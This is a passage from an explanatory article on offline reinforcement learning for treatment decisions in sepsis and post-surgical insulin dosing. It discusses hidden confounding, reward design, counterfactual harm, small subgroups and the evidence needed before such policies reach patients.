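| A dose with 6 precedents among 632 records | Yes |
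| A general preference for high vasopressor doses | Possibly; Ji and colleagues link it to small samples |
| Discharge from intensive care while still on a vasopressor | Not shown; they also found that a common way of preparing the data can bias the model |
| A high score for giving no treatment | No; the method compares patients who were not equally ill |
| Predicted survival for a patient with lung cancer | Probably not; the state leaves out the diagnosis |
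| Use of laboratory results before clinicians had them | No; this is a timing error, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge |

A stricter threshold would remove the first fault and perhaps the second, but not the missing diagnosis or the timing error, which would remain no matter how many patients had received each dose.

### Hidden reasons for treatment

Clinicians see things that the records omit, such as a patient's colour, her breathing or how frightened she looks. The resulting confounding can bias the estimated value of even the most common dose, so penalising unseen actions cannot correct it.

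Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, changed fitted Q-iteration to allow for a limited amount of hidden information. Let $u$ be what the clinician saw but did not record. They assume that it can change the odds of a treatment by a factor of at most $\Lambda$:

$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

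If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. Suppose half of the patients who look alike in the records received a drug. With $\Lambda=2$, a particular patient's true probability of receiving it could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

The method then asks how bad an action could be within this limit. In place of the average target $\bar y$ for similar patients who received the action, it uses

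$$c\,\bar y+(1-c)\,\bar y_{\text{worst}},\qquad c=\pi_b(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\Lambda}$$

where $\bar y_{\text{worst}}$ is the average among the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of those patients. With $\Lambda=2$, that is the worst third. The algorithm estimates the cut-off for the worst outcomes with a second regression, and includes a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in that cut-off.

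Here is the small hospital example with $\Lambda=2$, using only the recorded doses.

| State | Dose | Ordinary value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | −0.60 | −0.77 |
| Shock | 1 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | −0.18 | −0.245 |
| Low blood pressure | 1 | −0.10 | −0.165 |

The policy still gives dose 1 in both states, but its death rate could now be as high as 16.5 percent, compared with 16 percent under the clinicians' care. Moderate hidden confounding would therefore be enough to eliminate the apparent benefit of a policy that uses only well-recorded doses.

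Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 actions and up to 11 decisions. The reward was +1 for leaving hospital, −1 for death and 0 otherwise. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration produced a policy with strongly positive estimated values for most patients. When they re-evaluated that policy with $\Lambda=2$, its average value fell to slightly below zero, and about 1,600 starting states had values of −1 or lower. They conclude that the policy could do more harm than good.

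A policy trained with the robust method did better under the same test. Its average value stayed above zero, and about 1,000 starting states had values of −1 or lower. With $\Lambda=3$, even the robust values were mostly negative. No patient can do worse than −1 under this reward, so any estimate below that is a regression error. The exact figures therefore call for some caution. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say they did not intend the case study as a medical analysis.

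The robust policy also recommended different treatments as $\Lambda$ rose from 1 to 2.5. It assigned both fluid and vasopressor to more than ten times as many patients, and no treatment to many more. The case study does not report how often similar patients had received these treatments, so we cannot tell how many of the recommendations the records support. The method does not prevent unsupported recommendations, because it reweights recorded outcomes and there are none for dose 2 in shock. Its guarantee, like that of ordinary fitted Q-iteration, requires the records to cover every policy.

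Nobody can work out $\Lambda$ from the records, though doctors can judge whether a hidden factor is likely to matter more than a recorded one such as blood pressure. The method also assumes that hidden information does not carry over from one decision to the next. That might be true of a frightened expression, but it is false for an undiagnosed tumour, which affects the whole stay.

### Rewards that lead to the wrong treatment

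A program can estimate every value correctly and still recommend bad treatment if the reward is wrong. Many sepsis programs reward improvements in blood pressure, lactate or organ-failure scores, although these may be only weakly related to survival. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers of the AI Clinician cite clinical trial evidence that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen long-term survival.

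In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) tried to solve the problem by searching the records of 14,012 patients for the measurements most closely tied to death. They found two, the oxygen level in arterial blood and the time blood takes to clot, and added changes in both to the reward. But doctors should not always try to change a measurement just because it predicts death. Low oxygen is a sign of serious illness, and the trials suggest that raising it by the wrong means can do harm. Yu and Huang report a large reduction in estimated mortality, but their evidence comes entirely from old records.

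Designers sometimes attach a large penalty to forbidden treatments. Zhao advises against relying on this, since a larger expected gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. If a drug must never be given to patients with a certain allergy, it should not be among the program's options for those patients.

Even when the reward measures the right outcome, the policy with the best average can harm some patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two decision points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. If only the first treatment is surgery, the total falls to 29 and the rate of harm falls to 25%. Their method estimates the probability that an action leaves a patient worse off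 than a reference treatment would, subtracts a multiple of that probability from the reward, and then runs fitted Q-iteration as usual.

This probability is hard to estimate because no patient receives both treatments. In the small example, 30 percent of patients in shock die on dose 1 and 60 percent on dose 0. Dose 1 might harm nobody and save 30 percent of patients. It might also kill 30 percent who would have lived on dose 0 and save 60 percent who would have died on it. Both possibilities fit the records exactly. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how closely a patient's outcomes on the two treatments are related, and they recommend trying several assumptions.

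### Patients with few records

A large dataset can still contain very few patients of a particular kind. Desman and colleagues developed GLUCOSE with data from 6,148 patients, of whom 33 had type 1 diabetes and 11 were Native American. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so a low dose that suits most patients after heart surgery could be dangerous for them. If the data were split evenly, the main test set contained about five patients with type 1 diabetes. The second test database had two.

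Desman and colleagues checked subgroups by sex, race and diabetic status. In each subgroup, patients spent the most time in the target glucose range when their actual dose matched the recommended one. This is reassuring for large groups, but in a group of only a few patients, almost any pattern could be due to chance. Zhao cautions that a noisy finding of equal performance is not evidence of equal benefit.

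If the state records the type of diabetes, a pessimistic program can leave these patients' treatment to the clinician, as it should for the 84-year-old woman with kidney failure. This protects them from an unsupported recommendation, but they miss the benefit other patients get from the program.

### When usual care is poor

Leaving the decision to clinicians is safe only if clinicians usually decide well, because a program that always deferred to current practice would not improve on it. Desman and colleagues cite a study in which just 15 percent of patients had appropriate glucose control on the first day after heart surgery. In their own development data, 47.8 percent of patients had at least one reading above the recommended maximum, and 7.6 percent had at least one that was dangerously low.

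In the small example, returning every decision to the clinicians means that 16 percent of patients die, compared with 10 percent if everyone received dose 1. The six extra deaths per hundred patients result from caution about a dose that 150 patients have already received. They matter as much as deaths from a reckless recommendation, though people would be less likely to blame the software for them. Conservative Q-learning showed a mild form of this problem when it reproduced clinicians' reluctance to intensify diabetes treatment.

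Poor usual care does not make an unseen dose any safer, however. It only makes a trial of that dose more worthwhile.

### How far these systems have reached patients

Zhao sets out the evidence that a learned policy needs before and after it reaches patients as a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Doctors' review of the states, actions and reward |
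| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding and timing |
| Estimation | Is the policy likely to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Different rewards, hospitals and patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does the program help in real use? | Silent trials, randomised trials, controlled rollout |
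| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, with a plan for withdrawal |

A policy that recommends an action unseen in the data should not pass the second step. Researchers often skip that step and go straight to the third, where off-policy evaluation can score the same mistake highly.

Zhao's review of the literature through 2025 finds many policies but little evidence from using them in practice. Most acute-care studies train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and compare estimated rewards. Prospective studies are too few, and their outcomes too varied, to combine into an overall estimate of benefit.

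The AI Clinician's published evaluation is retrospective, although it used a second database from other hospitals. GLUCOSE has been tested slightly further. On past records, fitted Q-evaluation gave the program an average reward of 0.0 and the clinicians −1.29. Desman and colleagues had used those same test records to pick the best of 200 models, which tends to inflate the program's score. On patients from other hospitals, the program scored −0.63 and the clinicians −1.02, so the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

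They then asked doctors to judge the doses for 20 past patients. Two senior endocrinologists, who could see each patient's whole record, wrote down the doses they would have given. In the main test set, GLUCOSE differed from them by 0.9 units an hour on average, while the doctors who had treated the patients differed by 1.97. For patients from other hospitals, the averages were much closer, at 1.90 for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the treating doctors. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the program, rated its doses at least as highly as those of senior intensive-care doctors for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

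The endocrinologists' approval is useful evidence that the program does not make absurd recommendations. But none of the 20 patients received its doses, and expert approval cannot show how their glucose would have responded. The endocrinologists also knew how each patient had responded to the insulin actually given, which a doctor choosing a dose at the bedside cannot know.

Prospective evidence is easier to find where the risk is lower or the effect appears quickly. The randomised exercise prompts are one example, although studies of such programs usually measure what people do next rather than their long-term health. Zhao also cites a 2014 study that tested reinforcement learning for controlling the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. Researchers can measure the depth of anaesthesia within minutes, whereas a sepsis policy is meant to improve survival weeks later.

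For a sepsis or insulin program, the natural next step is a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its advice. This would show how often the software recommends something without precedent, whether the data arrive in time and whether the advice makes sense to the staff. It would not show whether an unseen dose works, because patients would still receive their usual treatment. To learn that, researchers would have to give the dose to patients in a controlled trial, and they would need the same grounds for expecting benefit as for any new treatment.
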